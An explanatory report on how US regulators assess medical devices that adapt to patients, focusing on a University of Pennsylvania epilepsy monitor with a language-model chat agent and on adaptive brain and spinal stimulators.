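# Safety assurance for medical devices that use language models and adapt to each patient

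## Medical device regulation and language models: the background

Safety assurance for a medical device means showing with evidence that the device's risks are acceptable given its benefits. This is harder when a device changes after release, and some experimental devices now change through conversations with patients. A language model, a program that is trained on large amounts of text and produces written replies, asks the patient what happened during an alarm. The patient answers in ordinary words, and the device uses the answer to adjust when it next raises an alarm or, in planned trials, how it stimulates the brain.

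Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania described an epilepsy monitor of this kind in 2026. In December 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, cleared a more conservative product, insulin software from UpDoc. The software pairs a language model with a fixed dosing rule. Both products fall under a system of device regulation that Congress set up in 1976.

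### What makes software a medical device

Under US law, an instrument, machine, implant or similar article is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose a disease or other condition, or to cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. The same applies to software. The test depends on the product's *intended use*, which is the general purpose intended by the people legally responsible for its labelling. According to FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), regulators can infer that intent from the company's statements, the product's design and how the company distributes it.

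A watch app that encourages exercise is probably not a device, while an app on the same watch that alerts a carer to a convulsive seizure is one. Congress has also excluded software for hospital administration, patient records and data transfer, along with some tools that help clinicians make decisions, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. A general-purpose language model is usually not a device either, but a product built on one may be.

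Language models make a device's intended use hard to define because they can produce text on almost anything. The FDA gives the example of software meant to summarise a consultation. If the model invents a diagnosis that nobody mentioned, the product is diagnosing, even if it is labelled only for summarising.

### Clearance, De Novo classification and approval

The FDA sorts devices into class I (low risk), class II (moderate) and class III (high). Makers of devices in every class must follow general controls, such as reporting adverse events. For class II devices, the agency can add special controls, which are requirements written for one type of device. Most class I devices don't need FDA review before sale. The rest generally reach the market by one of three routes, and epilepsy devices have used all three.

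For *clearance*, or 510(k), the maker must show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, meaning a device already legally on the market. For *approval*, or PMA, the maker must demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently of any predicate, according to FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*. *De Novo classification* is for a device of low to moderate risk that has no predicate. Without this route, the law would automatically place any new type of device in class III, however harmless.

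The first seizure monitor to read body signals other than brain waves went through the FDA's De Novo pathway. The company Brain Sentinel applied in 2014 with a sensor worn on the upper arm that detects muscle activity. Its study enrolled 199 patients at 11 epilepsy centres, according to FDA records republished on the site Innolitics. Three neurologists reviewed video and brain-wave recordings and decided by majority when a convulsive seizure had occurred. Among adults who wore the sensor properly, the device detected every seizure, with 0.51 false alarms per eight hours. Among all the adults in the study, including those whose sensor was in the wrong place, it detected 82%. The algorithm was the same in both groups, so a good part of the device's safety depends on whether someone puts it on correctly.

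The FDA classified the monitor in February 2017, which allowed later makers to use devices of that type as predicates. For example, the FDA (2025) cleared EpiWatch, a seizure alert app for the Apple Watch, as equivalent to a wristband called Embrace. Embrace has its own sensors and EpiWatch relies on Apple's, so the app's maker ran a clinical study to show that the difference raised no new safety questions. Clearance can therefore involve a good deal of evidence, but that evidence must show how the new device compares with an older one. The FDA expects this comparison to be difficult for generative AI, the family of models that produce new text or images. Even where the intended use matches an older device, the technology may well raise different questions of safety, which can make the new device ineligible for clearance.

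NeuroPace's RNS System is an example of a device that went through FDA approval. The implant senses brain activity and delivers electrical pulses to interrupt abnormal patterns. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) describes bench tests, implantation studies in rabbits and sheep, and a double-blind trial with 191 patients. After surgeons implanted the device, investigators randomly assigned the patients to have stimulation turned on or left off. The FDA also required a study after approval to determine whether results in ordinary practice differed from those of the trial. *Neurology* published that study as *Postapproval Study for Brain-Responsive Neurostimulation for Drug-Resistant Focal Epilepsy* (2026).

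### Hazards, risks and controls

All three routes depend on the same basic reasoning. A *hazard* is a possible source of harm. Its *risk* combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be, and a *risk control* is anything that lowers either. The maker lists the hazards, estimates the risk of each, adds controls, and then produces evidence that the controls work. For non-brain-wave seizure monitors, the Federal Register's *Classification of the Non-Electroencephalogram Physiological Signal Based Seizure Monitoring System* (2017) pairs hazards with controls:

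| Hazard | Controls and tests |
|---|---|
| Skin or tissue reaction | Biocompatibility evaluation |
| Shock or burn from a malfunction | Electrical, thermal and mechanical testing; electromagnetic testing; labelling |
| Interference with or from other electrical devices | Electromagnetic testing |
| Missed seizure or false alarm | Clinical and non-clinical performance testing; software testing and hazard analysis; labelling; training |

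The hazard in the last row is the one that becomes harder to manage when a monitor adjusts itself. The other hazards come mostly from hardware, such as the strap, which retraining the software doesn't change.

The RNS file contains a small example of the full argument. Engineers could not rule out that nearby radio-frequency identification equipment would disturb the implant's sensing and trigger stimulation the patient did not need. The FDA accepted that any such stimulation would stay within a safe range and match the settings the physician had already programmed, and the maker added a precaution to the labelling. The possible harm is limited because a physician chose the settings. If software could choose them, someone would have to show again that the harm is limited.

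Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises an August 2026 paper in which the FDA suggests a simple way of ranking the risk of generative AI on two axes. The first is what the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, and the second is what happens if someone relies on a wrong output. Neither axis measures how often the output is wrong, so the error rate still has to come from testing.

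### Language models, agents and fine-tuning

A language model is a formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets the weights so that the formula predicts the next word of a text as well as possible. To write a reply, the software computes a probability for each possible next word (strictly, each word fragment), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats.

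The software usually picks each word partly by chance, which is one reason the same question can get different answers. Suppose a patient describes a shaking arm, and the model's probabilities for the next word of its summary are 0.6 for "seizure", 0.3 for "tremor" and 0.1 for "cramp". If the software picks with these probabilities, about four runs in ten will produce a word other than "seizure". Developers can reduce this variation by lowering a setting called temperature. At temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At *T* = 0.5, the probabilities become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As *T* approaches zero, the probability of picking the most likely word approaches one.

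A low temperature makes answers more repeatable but not necessarily correct. A model can produce the same false statement on every run, and developers call a falsehood stated confidently a hallucination. The FDA notes that slightly rephrasing a request can change the response, and that nobody can reasonably test every input when patients can type whatever they like.

*Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller and more specific set of examples. For each example, the training program compares the model's output with the desired answer and adjusts the weights a little to make that answer more probable. Developers can also fine-tune a seizure detector this way, using recordings of body signals instead of text. Because all inputs pass through the same weights, training on one kind of case can alter the results for others. A device can also change without fine-tuning. For example, a language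 model's replies shift when the software gives it stored notes about the patient, even though its weights stay the same.

Most device makers don't train a language model from scratch but start from a *foundation model*, a large general-purpose model that often belongs to another company. The device maker may know little about the model's training data and may not control when the owner updates it. According to Covington, the FDA's position is that the device maker is still responsible for evaluating the finished device.

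An *agent* is a language model inside software that lets it plan a multi-step task and call other programs to carry out the steps. To find out why an alarm went off last night, an agent might fetch the recording, run a detector on it, ask the patient a question and save the reply. A person may notice a wrong sentence from a chatbot, but an agent's mistake can end up as a wrong database entry that the next step relies on.

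### Measuring a detector

Judging whether a seizure detector has improved or deteriorated requires counting its hits and errors. Suppose a patient has 10 seizures in ten days (240 hours) of monitoring. The detector catches 8, misses 2, and raises 24 false alarms.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of real seizures that the detector catches | 8 / 10 | 0.80 |
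| Precision | Share of alarms that match a real seizure | 8 / (8 + 24) | 0.25 |
| False alarm rate | Alarms per hour that match no real seizure | 24 / 240 | 0.10 per hour |
| F1 score | Sensitivity and precision combined | 2 × 0.80 × 0.25 / (0.80 + 0.25) | about 0.38 |

The F1 score is a harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a detector that sounds constantly scores poorly. It weights missed seizures and false alarms equally, which is a weakness for safety purposes. A detector that caught only 3 of the 10 seizures and raised 3 false alarms would also score about 0.38, though most families would not consider the two detectors interchangeable.

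Precision can mislead in a different way, because it depends on the patient as well as the detector. If the same detector were used on someone who has one seizure in ten days, only about 3% of its alarms would be real. In EpiWatch's clearance study, according to Innolitics, the app caught 46 of 47 seizures and raised a false alarm about once every twelve days, yet only 45% of its alarms were real. Those patients were in hospital monitoring units, where seizures are probably more frequent than at home.

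There is also a trade-off between sensitivity and false alarms. Lowering the adjustable threshold on Brain Sentinel's monitor catches more seizures but causes more false alarms. The FDA's rule for these monitors therefore requires makers to report both figures. It refers to sensitivity as "positive percent agreement", a term used when the reference is expert judgement rather than certain truth. A device that learns at home has no panel of neurologists to provide that reference.

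### One judgement, many versions

According to the Congressional Research Service, regulators evaluate a medical device at a point in time and expect it to remain largely unchanged in use. A maker that wants to change its device significantly usually has to make another submission to the FDA, although Congress now allows makers to get some planned changes authorised in advance. This system works tolerably well for a new battery or an annual software release, but poorly for a device that adjusts itself from week to week. As of November 2024, the FDA had not authorised any device whose AI model keeps learning in use.

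FDA has since sought views on accepting more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards, as Covington reports. Its 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states explicitly that it is neither guidance nor policy, so makers do not yet know whether FDA will make this change.

Suppose the maker of the detector with a sensitivity of 0.80 measured that figure in a careful study, used it to win clearance, and sold a version that retrains every week on what the patient reports. After the first retraining, the detector's weights differ from the ones in the study. Its sensitivity might now be 0.90 or 0.60, and nobody can tell from the study, because it didn't test the version now on the patient's wrist.

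## The Pennsylvania epilepsy study: a monitor that learns from patients' answers

A University of Pennsylvania team built a seizure detector that could retrain every three hours, but did not use the retrained versions with patients. *An Implantable Device that Converses with Patients and Learns to Co-Manage Epilepsy* (Goldblum, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and its first test on 13 adults in a hospital epilepsy unit. The team posted it as a preprint before *Nature Medicine* published the study in October 2026.

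The prototype used hospital recording equipment, although the preprint's title refers to an implant. Eleven patients wore electrodes on the scalp and two had them inside the skull, all as part of their ordinary clinical care. The preprint opens with an imagined veteran whose implant texts him after he drinks a beer and stimulates his brain to prevent a seizure. The prototype sent patients alerts, asked them questions and answered theirs, but it had no control over their treatment.

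The closest precedent the team cites is an Australian pilot study of 15 people, in which an implant drove a device worn on the belt. The device showed a red, blue or white light for high, low or uncertain seizure risk. Patients could not talk to the device, and researchers had to retrain its algorithms by hand, typically months apart.

### From brain signal to training label

Hospital software streamed each patient's electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, to a secure cloud service in one-second segments. Programs there removed electrical noise and passed the signal to a seizure detector already trained on other recordings. For scalp EEG, the detector was SPaRCNet, a neural network trained on more than 6,000 recordings from 2,711 patients. For electrodes inside the skull, it was ONCET, an unpublished model trained on recordings from 87 patients.

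SPaRCNet sorts each ten-second window of EEG into one of six patterns. The team found that its seizure category missed too many seizures, so they instead used the probability of a related pattern, repeating discharges on one side of the brain. They suspect that SPaRCNet was misclassifying some seizures as this pattern.

One high probability was not enough to count as a seizure. The software kept a running total:

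*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + *p*(*t*) − *k*)

Here *p*(*t*) is the probability for the current window and *k* is a threshold. The software declared a seizure when *S* passed 3. With *k* at 0.4, a window with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.5 to *S*, so it takes seven such windows in a row to trigger a detection. After a single such window, a few quiet ones bring *S* back to zero. The software also recalculated *k* from the last few minutes of signal, so the same stretch of EEG could count as a seizure at one time of day and not at another, without any retraining.

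The app on the patient's phone checked for new detections every 30 seconds and passed on only the more convincing ones. Scalp detections needed an average probability of at least 0.80 and a peak of at least 0.95, and detections from inside the skull had to last more than a minute. The app sent no seizure notifications between 9 p.m. and 8 a.m.

This filter seems to have removed most of the detector's output. At the median rate of 0.58 false alarms an hour, one patient's detector would produce about 56 in four days, roughly the median time patients spent in the study. All the patients together received 58 seizure alerts.

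Each alert prompted the patient to report whether a seizure had occurred by answering yes, no or uncertain. Patients confirmed 9 of the 58 alerts, rejected 22, marked 10 as uncertain and left 17 unanswered. They answered 45% of the alerts within ten minutes. Experts later judged that none of the uncertain events was a seizure (the preprint gives their number as ten in one place and nine in another).

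The software then turned the patient's answers into training labels. It labeled EEG windows 1 if they overlapped a confirmed seizure and 0 if they didn't, except for detections that the patient had ignored or marked as uncertain, which it left out. If the detector missed a seizure, nobody asked the patient about it, so it went into training as ordinary brain activity.

Every three hours, a training program would use any new answers to fine-tune that patient's copy of the detector, then save the result.

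### What the language model did

The language model was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, in a version that meets US rules on health data. It handled the conversation and played no part in detecting seizures in the EEG.

A moderation step first screened each patient's message and blocked unsafe or inappropriate content. A router then classified the message as general chat or a question about the patient's data. For a data question, the system checked that the request was clear and within its scope, then passed it to a data agent.

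If a patient asked whether they had had any seizures overnight, for example, the agent would find the database tables that held seizure events, write a query, read the result and write a reply, with a chart if that helped. It could make up to 25 calls to other software before stopping. Ordinary program code restricted every query to that patient's records, so privacy did not depend on the language model writing the query correctly. A second moderation step checked the reply before the patient saw it.

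The patients and the system exchanged 1,307 messages. The system started 900 of them, many with surveys about mood, sleep and energy. Patients started the other 407, of which 360 were general chat and the rest, about one in nine, were requests for data. Patients seem to have used the app mostly to talk or to log how they felt.

| Component | Result |
|---|---|
| Router: sent the message to the right place | 70 of 78 (89.7%) |
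| Data agent: completed the retrieval task | 35 of 38 (92.1%) |
| Moderation of patients' messages: blocked | 6 of 407 |
| Moderation of the language model's messages: flagged | 0 of 908 |
| Median time to reply, general chat | 1.95 seconds |
| Median time to reply, data agent | 8.69 seconds |

*Patients Talk Back to Epilepsy Monitors in Real Time* (2026), a news item based on a National Institutes of Health (NIH) release, reports that the system accurately answered over 92% of questions about brain activity. This matches the count of 35 accurate answers out of 38. The count excludes seven chat messages that the router mistakenly sent to the data agent, which is reasonable if the aim is to measure the agent alone.

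This figure measures only whether the agent fetched and analysed what was in the database. The database held the seizure detector's output, including false alarms, so a patient who asked about last night could get a count that matched the database but included seizures that never happened.

The moderation results need similar caution. All six blocked messages were harmless. An early version of the filter had ignored context, and in one case autocorrect had changed a word. Human reviewers and the filter both found that none of the language model's 908 messages was unsafe. This is reassuring about those messages but weak evidence about the filter, because it had no unsafe messages to catch.

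The news item also describes the interface as based on "super intelligence". *Demo*, an earlier workshop presentation by the team, used the plainer term "agentic AI". Seven patients had tried the interface by then.

### How retraining changed the detector

The patients' answers were used to retrain the seizure detectors, SPaRCNet and ONCET. The agent kept the conversation history, but GPT-4o-mini's weights did not change. Press accounts tend not to distinguish the language model from the detectors that read the EEG. *AI platform lets patients communicate with their medical devices* (2026), for instance, describes patients teaching "the system."

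Before retraining, the detectors had a median sensitivity of 0.83 and a median false alarm rate of 0.58 an hour, or about 14 a day. Both were measured against the seizures that hospital staff had marked on the recordings. Goldblum and colleagues then ran two analyses, each using different labels provided by the patients.

The larger analysis used button presses instead of answers from the app. Patients in the unit have a button to press when they feel a seizure, and the researchers treated the period from one minute before each press to two minutes after it as a seizure. All 13 patients had the button, but the app's question about seizures was added only after the first four had taken part. The second analysis used the answers given in the app. Nine patients had this feature, and six of them had given answers that the researchers could train on.

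| | Push-button alarms | Answers in the app |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 13 | 6 |
| Median sensitivity of the patients' labels | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Median precision of the patients' labels | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Median fall in false alarms, on data after each retraining | 77.8% (p = 0.001) | 73.4% (p = 0.109) |
| Median fall in false alarms, whole stay | 77.3% (p = 0.001) | 76.3% (p = 0.078) |
| Median rise in F1 score, on data after each retraining | 115.4% (p = 0.008) | 159.1% (p = 0.031) |
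| Median rise in F1 score, whole stay | 66.2% (p = 0.002) | 190.3% (p = 0.031) |

The two falls in false alarms look similar, but only the push-button result is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if retraining made no difference. The team used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks patients by the size of the change in their false alarms and adds up the ranks of those whose false alarms rose. With six patients, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns of rises and falls, all equally likely if retraining does nothing. In the app analysis, the ranks of the patients whose false alarms rose added up to 4. Seven of the 64 patterns give a total of 4 or less, so the p-value is 7/64, or 0.109.

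A total of 4 also means that false alarms increased for one or two of the six patients, since it must come from either one patient ranked fourth or two ranked first and third. The median of 73.4% does not show this. When a device retrains separately for each person, the patients whose false alarms increased matter at least as much as the typical patient.

The labels from the app had a median sensitivity of 0.00, which means that for most of the six patients, the seizures they confirmed matched none of those that experts had marked. Some patients would not have noticed or remembered a seizure. The app's design probably contributed too, because it asked only about detections that passed its filter and sent no notifications at night. The precision of 1.00 is less impressive than it looks, because the scoring apparently gave a precision of 1.00 to patients who never confirmed a seizure.

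So the detectors in the app analysis learned mostly from "no" answers. They could learn which patterns to ignore, but had very little data showing what the patient's seizures look like. The results fit this interpretation, since false alarms fell while sensitivity stayed about the same. Goldblum and colleagues also describe the retraining as a recalibration that reduces false alarms.

Fewer false alarms alone would prove little, since a detector that never sounded would have none. It is reassuring that sensitivity held steady, but patients had a median of only two seizures after joining the study, and missing one of two would halve the detector's sensitivity for that patient.

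The percentages also make the results look somewhat better than they are. The 115.4% rise in F1 corresponds to a median gain of 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1. The fall in false alarms was more substantial, with a median of 0.305 an hour in the same analysis, or about seven a day. Even so, a detector that started at 14 false alarms a day and improved by 77.8% would still produce about three a day. EpiWatch, the cleared watch app, produced about one every twelve days, but it looks only for convulsive seizures, which are easier to detect, so the two are not directly comparable. The Pennsylvania figures also appear to count detections before the phone's filter, so they do not measure how often a patient's phone would buzz.

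The October announcement, *Patients Talk Back to Epilepsy Monitors in Real Time*, gives slightly different numbers from the preprint, perhaps because the analysis changed before journal publication. It reports that patients responded to more than 67% of seizure alerts, compared with 70.6% in the preprint, and that their feedback cut false alarms by 80% and feedback from experts cut them by another 2%.

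### The patients never used a retrained detector

Every alert during the hospital stays came from the original, unchanged detector, so no patient experienced the real-time reduction claimed in that news item's headline about patients "cutting false alarms by 80%". Goldblum and colleagues kept the original detector for safety, because a badly retrained one might have issued inaccurate alarms that affected the patient. The preprint's wording contributes to the confusion, because the abstract describes an agent that "automatically retrains itself" and the explanation appears only in the methods.

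The team tested the retrained detectors afterwards by replaying each patient's recordings in order. At each three-hour mark, they fine-tuned the detector on the labels collected by then and scored it on later EEG. To calculate the figures for the whole stay, they switched to each new version as soon as it would have become available.

This is a sensible way to test whether a patient's earlier labels help a detector classify that patient's later EEG, and the push-button analysis suggests that they do. But this method can't show what would happen if the retrained detector ran live, because the recorded answers were responses to the original detector's alerts. A retrained detector would have sent different alerts and collected different answers, which would then have been used in the next round of training. If it had stopped detecting one kind of seizure, the app would also have stopped asking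 patients about that kind.

### Safeguards on training

The first of the study's several protections on retraining let the program skip an update. The program set aside 15% of the labelled data to check the detector and measured its AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen seizure window than to a randomly chosen ordinary one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The program skipped the update if the AUROC was above 0.98, because there was almost nothing left to gain, or below 0.5, because the patient's answers were probably wrong.

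The check is good at catching answers that flatly contradict the detector. But because it compares the detector with the patient's own answers, it will miss mistakes they share. It also needs at least one confirmed seizure, because the score can't be calculated for a patient who has only answered "no".

The second protection limited how much of the detector could change. The program froze most of the network's layers and trained only a few, in small steps. This reduces the risk of *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses what it learned earlier as it learns from new examples. If performance did not improve over two passes through the data, the program unfroze another layer.

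The third was a penalty for departing from the original detector. Suppose the original gives a window a seizure probability of 0.8, and the patient then reports a false alarm. Training on that label alone would push the probability, *p*, towards zero. With the penalty, for a detector that chooses only between seizure and no seizure, the program minimises

−ln(1 − *p*) + 0.5 × [0.8 ln(0.8/*p*) + 0.2 ln(0.2/(1 − *p*))]

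The first term penalizes disagreement with the patient. The bracket is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones, and the team gave it a weight of 0.5. The sum is lowest when *p* is about 0.27. A single answer can therefore still turn a confident detection into a probable non-event, but the original detector's output keeps some influence. The team added the divergence term mainly because seizures are rare, and a detector trained on so many ordinary windows can drift into classifying everything as ordinary.

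Clinicians also provided corrections. The system was designed to pick, at the end of each day, the ten 90-second segments that the detector classified with the least certainty and send them to a clinician to label. These segments total 15 minutes of EEG out of 24 hours. The approach follows *Annotating neurophysiologic data at scale with optimized human input* (Xu, Scheid and colleagues, 2025), earlier work by the same group that used recordings from implanted devices.

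In a test of this method on recorded data, with labels from EEG technicians, false alarms fell by 86.6% (p = 0.031) and the F1 score rose by 271.5% (p = 0.016). The published statistics correspond to about six patients, so it would be unwise to attribute the difference between the 77.8% and the 86.6% to expert labeling. The method selects segments where the detector is uncertain, so a seizure that it confidently classifies as normal activity may never reach the clinician.

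### Safeguards on the ward

An investigator also read every patient's message history at least once a day. Penn Medicine's AI governance committee, which the health system first set up for this project, reviewed the use of AI before the study began. The team enrolled only adults who could give consent, use a smartphone app and communicate in English, and excluded people whose cognitive impairment would have kept them from taking part meaningfully.

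The ward was probably the strongest safeguard. Staff already monitored the patients continuously by video and EEG, and Goldblum and colleagues cite this supervision as one reason for choosing the unit. A missed alert or misleading reply would have done limited harm there. The team now plans larger studies with patients at home and is preparing a trial in which the platform would help to adjust brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease. *AI platform lets patients communicate with their medical devices* reports that the researchers expect personalised systems to need only rare clinical supervision. The study did not test this, because its patients were supervised throughout.

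### The limits of thirteen patients

The team acknowledges most of the study's weaknesses. Thirteen patients from one hospital took part for a median of under five days. Some people declined because they didn't want to join research, so those who agreed may have been keener on technology than most. Patients received $25 for each day of participation, and they might answer fewer alerts at home without payment or anyone checking in. The usability score, a very good 83 out of 100, comes from five patients.

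The researchers chose their detectors because they had been validated, ran quickly and gave reliable probabilities, although better ones were available. They expect a better starting model to improve the results, and suggest starting with a highly sensitive detector and using patients' answers to reduce its false alarms. This approach would suit the labels they collected. They also acknowledge that such a device would have to prove its value through fewer or milder seizures and fewer emergency visits, and that showing this may require controlled trials.

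Another limitation is that the 58 alerts came from more than one version of the app. The team kept the detector fixed during the stays but kept improving the app between patients. When few people responded to alerts, the researchers changed the thresholds for sending them and moved the question into a pop-up window. Later patients responded more often and more accurately.

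## What "fixed" and "adaptive" mean for a medical device

In the Pennsylvania study, the seizure detector did not change during a patient's stay, while the agent's record of the conversation grew. The team also changed the app between patients. "Adaptive" could refer to a change in any of these parts, and some companies use the word for a device that only reacts to the body. Each kind of change makes a different part of the safety evidence out of date.

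A simple formula helps to separate them:

output = *f*(input, settings, memory, weights)

The *input* is whatever reaches the device at that moment, such as a stretch of brain signal or a message from the patient. *Settings* are values that someone can choose, such as an alarm threshold or a maximum current. *Memory* is information about the patient that the software stores during use and consults later. *Weights* are the parameters learned in training, and *f* is the program code that turns the other four into an alarm, a dose or a reply. Many devices have no memory or weights.

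### Six kinds of change, and drift

| Kind of device or change | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Locked algorithm, constant output | Nothing | Brain stimulation at one programmed level |
| Locked algorithm that responds to the body | Input | An implant that raises the current when a brain signal gets stronger |
| Personalised settings within a locked algorithm | Settings | A clinician moves the threshold for one patient |
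| Memory adaptation | Memory | A language model receives stored notes about the patient |
| Weight updates for one patient | Weights | The Pennsylvania detector, retrained on a patient's answers |
| New version from the maker or the foundation model's supplier | Code, weights or both, usually for all patients | A software release, or a supplier's replacement model |

An algorithm is locked if its code and weights do not change in use. It can still behave very differently from hour to hour or from patient to patient, because its inputs and settings differ.

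A maker can create a new version of a device without changing the model's weights by rewriting the prompt, the standing instructions that a language model usually receives with each message. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists prompts among the components through which these devices can evolve. The foundation model's owner may also update the model, so the consultancy Innolitics advises makers, in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), to negotiate for a fixed model version and notice of changes.

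Drift can happen with no change to the software. Suppose a clinician sets an implant's thresholds, and the patient later starts a drug that weakens the brain signal it measures. The signal now rarely reaches the thresholds, so the implant keeps the current at its minimum. The treatment has changed under the same rule and settings. A test on old recordings would not reveal this. According to Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* (2025), the FDA has similarly said that such tests and fixed benchmarks provide a baseline but are not designed to predict behaviour in changing real-world conditions.

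### BrainSense: adaptive stimulation with a fixed rule

Deep brain stimulation eases some symptoms of Parkinson's disease by sending electrical pulses through electrodes in the brain. Conventional stimulation runs continuously at a level a clinician has programmed. In February 2025 the FDA approved Medtronic's BrainSense Adaptive, a feature that raises and lowers the current automatically.

The implant measures electrical rhythms of 8 to 30 cycles per second around the electrode. These rhythms tend to be stronger when stiffness and slowness are worse. FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025) describes two ways the implant can respond to this signal. In single-threshold mode, the current rises when the signal is above a threshold and falls when it is below. In dual-threshold mode, the current rises when the signal is above an upper threshold, falls when it is below a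 lower one, and stays the same in between. Single-threshold mode is much faster. In the main trial, an increase in current typically took a quarter of a second in single-threshold mode and two and a half minutes in dual-threshold mode.

The clinician chooses the thresholds and must also set a minimum and maximum current for each patient. The hardware accepts limits from 0 to 25.5 milliamps, but in dual-threshold mode the average minimum was 2.1 milliamps and the average maximum was 3.0. For a patient with those limits, the current stops rising at 3.0 milliamps however strong the signal becomes. A patient who dislikes the effect can pause the adaptive mode, which returns the implant to a constant level set by the clinician.

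BrainSense therefore has a locked algorithm that responds to the body and has personalised settings, but does not learn from the patient. However, the same brain signal can have different effects depending on the current a moment earlier. A strong signal raises the current if it is at 2.5 milliamps, but does nothing if it is already at 3.0. So the rule gives the same output for the same input only if the input includes the recent past. This carries little risk because the implant retains only a current between two limits and some short timers.

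A fixed rule can still fail when the input isn't what its designers expected. In a patient with two separate stimulators, one could detect the other's pulses and adjust the current in response. Under the labelling, clinicians should not use the adaptive mode in such patients.

The feature was also a new version of an existing device. Medtronic had built the software into its Percept PC implant, approved by the FDA in June 2020, but had left it switched off. After the 2025 approval, clinicians could turn it on in patients who already had the implant, without further surgery.

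### The ADAPT-PD trial

*Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* (Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues, 2024) points out that before the trial, the field had no defined method for setting up adaptive stimulation. Medtronic tested both modes at ten centres in the United States, Canada and Europe. The 85 people who enrolled already had the implant and were stable on continuous stimulation.

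After about a month of baseline measurements, clinicians had up to two months to set up and adjust the adaptive modes. Patients who found both modes acceptable then used each for 30 days, in random order and without knowing which was which. Those who found only one acceptable used that one. All patients knew they had moved from continuous to adaptive stimulation, so their expectations could have affected the results.

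Patients recorded their condition in a diary every half hour. The main measure was the number of good hours, when treatment controlled their symptoms without causing troublesome involuntary movements. A patient counted as a success if they lost less than two good hours a day compared with continuous stimulation, so someone who went from twelve good hours to ten and a half would still count.

The trial's original margin allowed a reduction of one standard deviation, according to the report of its results, *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (*JAMA Neurology*, 2025). FDA reviewers noticed that this margin depended on how much the patients' results varied, which made a false success more likely. The two-hour margin that replaced it was stricter, but because it was set after the trial, the FDA treated the results as descriptive and drew no formal statistical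 conclusion.

The table covers the trial's primary group. It leaves out 17 patients with a newer kind of directional stimulation, whom the trial analysed separately.

| | Single threshold | Dual threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the main analysis | 35 | 40 |
| Successes | 78.9% | 91.0% |
| Lower confidence limit | 59.4% | 75.6% |
| Successes, counting patients who tried the mode and found it unacceptable as failures | 64.2% | 79.1% |
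| Lower confidence limit for that figure | 46.0% | 62.6% |
| Average change in good hours per day | +0.6 | +1.3 |
| Average change in hours with poorly controlled symptoms | −0.7 | −1.6 |

The headline figures of 79% and 91% exclude people who tried a mode during set-up and rejected it. Including them gives 64% and 79%, which are more useful to a patient deciding whether to try adaptive stimulation. The lower confidence limit for single-threshold mode then falls below 50%, the trial's original goal. Dual-threshold mode did better, and its average gain exceeded one hour a day, the threshold for clinical significance in the FDA summary.

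The *JAMA Neurology* paper concludes that adaptive stimulation was "tolerable, effective, and safe" in these patients, and Medtronic's *Groundbreaking study published in the Journal of the American Medical Association* (2025) also says the trial demonstrated effectiveness. FDA more cautiously concluded that the study's limitations ruled out a definitive answer on whether adaptive stimulation works better than continuous stimulation, and approved the feature as an option for carefully selected patients. These conclusions are compatible if "effective" means that most people who tolerated the new mode did about as well as before, which is what the main measure tested. Of 40 patients, 28 preferred dual-threshold mode to their earlier treatment, and 4 preferred the earlier treatment.

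A fixed rule can still cause side effects while clinicians look for the right settings. Stimulation-related side effects occurred in 4.7% of patients before adaptive stimulation began, 55.7% during set-up and 28.3% during the test months. The trial counted complaints that only needed reprogramming, and the patients who tolerated the modes worst had left by the test months, so the figures exaggerate both the rise and the later fall. About 95% of these side effects had resolved by the end of 2023, mostly after clinicians reprogrammed the implant, switched modes or paused the adaptive one. The FDA still advises clinicians to set aside enough time for set-up and to make sure patients can get unscheduled appointments.

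### HFX iQ: learning before release

Nevro markets HFX iQ, its spinal cord stimulator for chronic pain, as more than "adaptive", telling patients that the device "learns from you". When the FDA approved it in October 2022, Brusco (2022) described it as a system that "learns from patients". At its launch in March 2023, Nevro's chief executive, Keith Grossman, promised that it "gets smarter over time" (Brusco, 2023).

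With HFX iQ, patients report their pain, medication and activity in a phone app, and the software recommends a stimulation setting. Nevro's *Introducing HFX AdaptivAI* says in a footnote that HFX iQ "uses a fixed set of instructions" to make these recommendations. Another footnote describes the customised programs as parameters that the physician defined in advance.

Most of the learning seems to have happened before release. Grossman explained in *FDA Approves Device That Uses Artificial Intelligence to Treat Chronic Pain* that Nevro developed the algorithm from its database of earlier patients, looking for the programs most likely to bring relief. Going by Nevro's own description, HFX iQ is a locked algorithm with personalised settings. It "learns from you" only in the sense that a fixed rule takes your answers into account, so a bad week may change your recommendation but not the algorithm.

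### How the FDA's wording has changed

In its April 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, the FDA defines "adaptive" more narrowly than Medtronic or Nevro does. The paper describes a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input and "does not change with use". Its examples include look-up tables, decision trees and complex classifiers, so even a large neural network can be locked.

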